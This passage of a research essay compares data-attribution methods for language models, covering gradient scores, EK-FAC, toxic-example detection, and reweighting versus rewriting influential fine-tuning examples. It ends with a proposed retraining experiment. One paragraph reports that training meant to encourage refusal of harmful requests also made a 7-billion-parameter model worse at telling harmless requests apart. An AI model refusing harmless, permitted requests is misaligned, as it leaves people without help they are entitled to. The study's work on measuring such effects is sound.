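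| Tracing facts, Pythia-1b | – | 30.5 | 37.6 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| Tracing facts, Llama 3.1-8B | – | 31.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 49.1 |

Neither gradient method beat the average of three random selections in any fine-tuning test, though most differences were small and the random selections themselves differed by up to 1.5 points. In pretraining, a classifier for educational text did best, at 50.6%, with about a tenth of the computation that the gradients needed.

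Gradients were more useful for tracing facts, at least on the smaller model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, internal states matched the best gradient method and easily beat LESS, although Jiao and colleagues write that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines on this task. The plain inner product found only 22.6% on the larger model, less than keyword matching did.

How well LESS found toxic examples depended on what else was in the data. Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals to toxic requests, which look like toxic examples but teach the opposite. LESS's area under the precision-recall curve then fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on the larger model, while the score for WildGuard, a model built to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The gradients apparently matched the style and subject of the examples more than their intent.

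Using EK-FAC to add curvature to the inner product made little difference on this task. On Pythia-1b, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.57 without the refusals and fell from 0.33 to 0.31 with them. With the refusals, scaling the gradients to length one worked better, giving a score of 0.47. Better curvature estimates therefore improve some rankings but don't fix every weakness of gradient scores.

### Deleting, up-weighting and rewriting influential examples

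A ranking can also be useful without making the predictions that justify it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that nobody can answer. They took the top and bottom 2.5% of the ranking for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then retrained each model after one of three changes:

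- deleting the selected examples;
- doubling their weight;
- keeping their instructions but replacing the responses, either with ones that decline to answer or with ones that answer.

Deleting and doubling the selected examples follow the influence formula most directly. Their effects were weak and unstable, sometimes went the wrong way, and were not reliably better than those of the same changes to random examples. Giving the examples other weights produced no clearer pattern. Rewriting the responses had much larger effects in the intended direction, and worked considerably better on the selected examples than on random ones.

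A further experiment on refusing harmful requests gave similar results. On HarmBench, one of the safety tests, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841. Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples should have raised the score but lowered it to 0.816. Rewriting the same examples to refuse gave 0.859, and rewriting them to comply gave 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. The training that encouraged refusal also made the model worse at distinguishing harmless requests, and its score on a test of this fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

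Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find useful places to intervene even when they don't predict the effect of reweighting. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a score for failing a retraining test, but it defends a weaker claim than the one usually made for influence functions. Many of the selected examples involved questions without an answer, so part of the benefit may come from finding the right subject. Subject doesn't explain all of the benefit, because examples chosen for how strongly the model represented them as unanswerable worked less well when Luo and colleagues rewrote them to decline.

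If usefulness is the standard, we can validate probing without influence functions by testing it directly on the same task against random selection, keyword matching and gradients.

### Testing a prompting score against retraining

DATE-LM's list of attribution methods doesn't include a prompting score, and neither do the comparisons by Sindlinger and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. An experiment with the LDS could fill this gap:

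1. Take 5,000 examples from Alpaca and 5,000 short questions and answers, and set aside 100 Alpaca instructions as targets for both pools.
2. Score every example with probing, using both the share of targets improved and the average gain. Score them with the inner product, EK-FAC and BM25 as well.
3. Draw 200 random halves of each pool and fine-tune a model on each half with three seeds, which takes 600 short runs for each pool.
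4. For each half, add up the scores of its examples. Correlate these totals with the average log-likelihood that the fine-tuned models give to the target answers.
5. Compare the results from different seeds to find the highest correlation that the noise allows.

With 200 random halves, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.07, small enough to distinguish a good score from a poor one. Random halves are a weak test of the very top of a ranking, so the experiment should also include fine-tuning on each method's top 500 examples and on random sets of the same size.

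The short questions and answers would be the most informative pool. If probing and the inner product again correlate at only 0.10 there, they can't both correlate above 0.74 with retraining, and the experiment could show which is closer to retraining.
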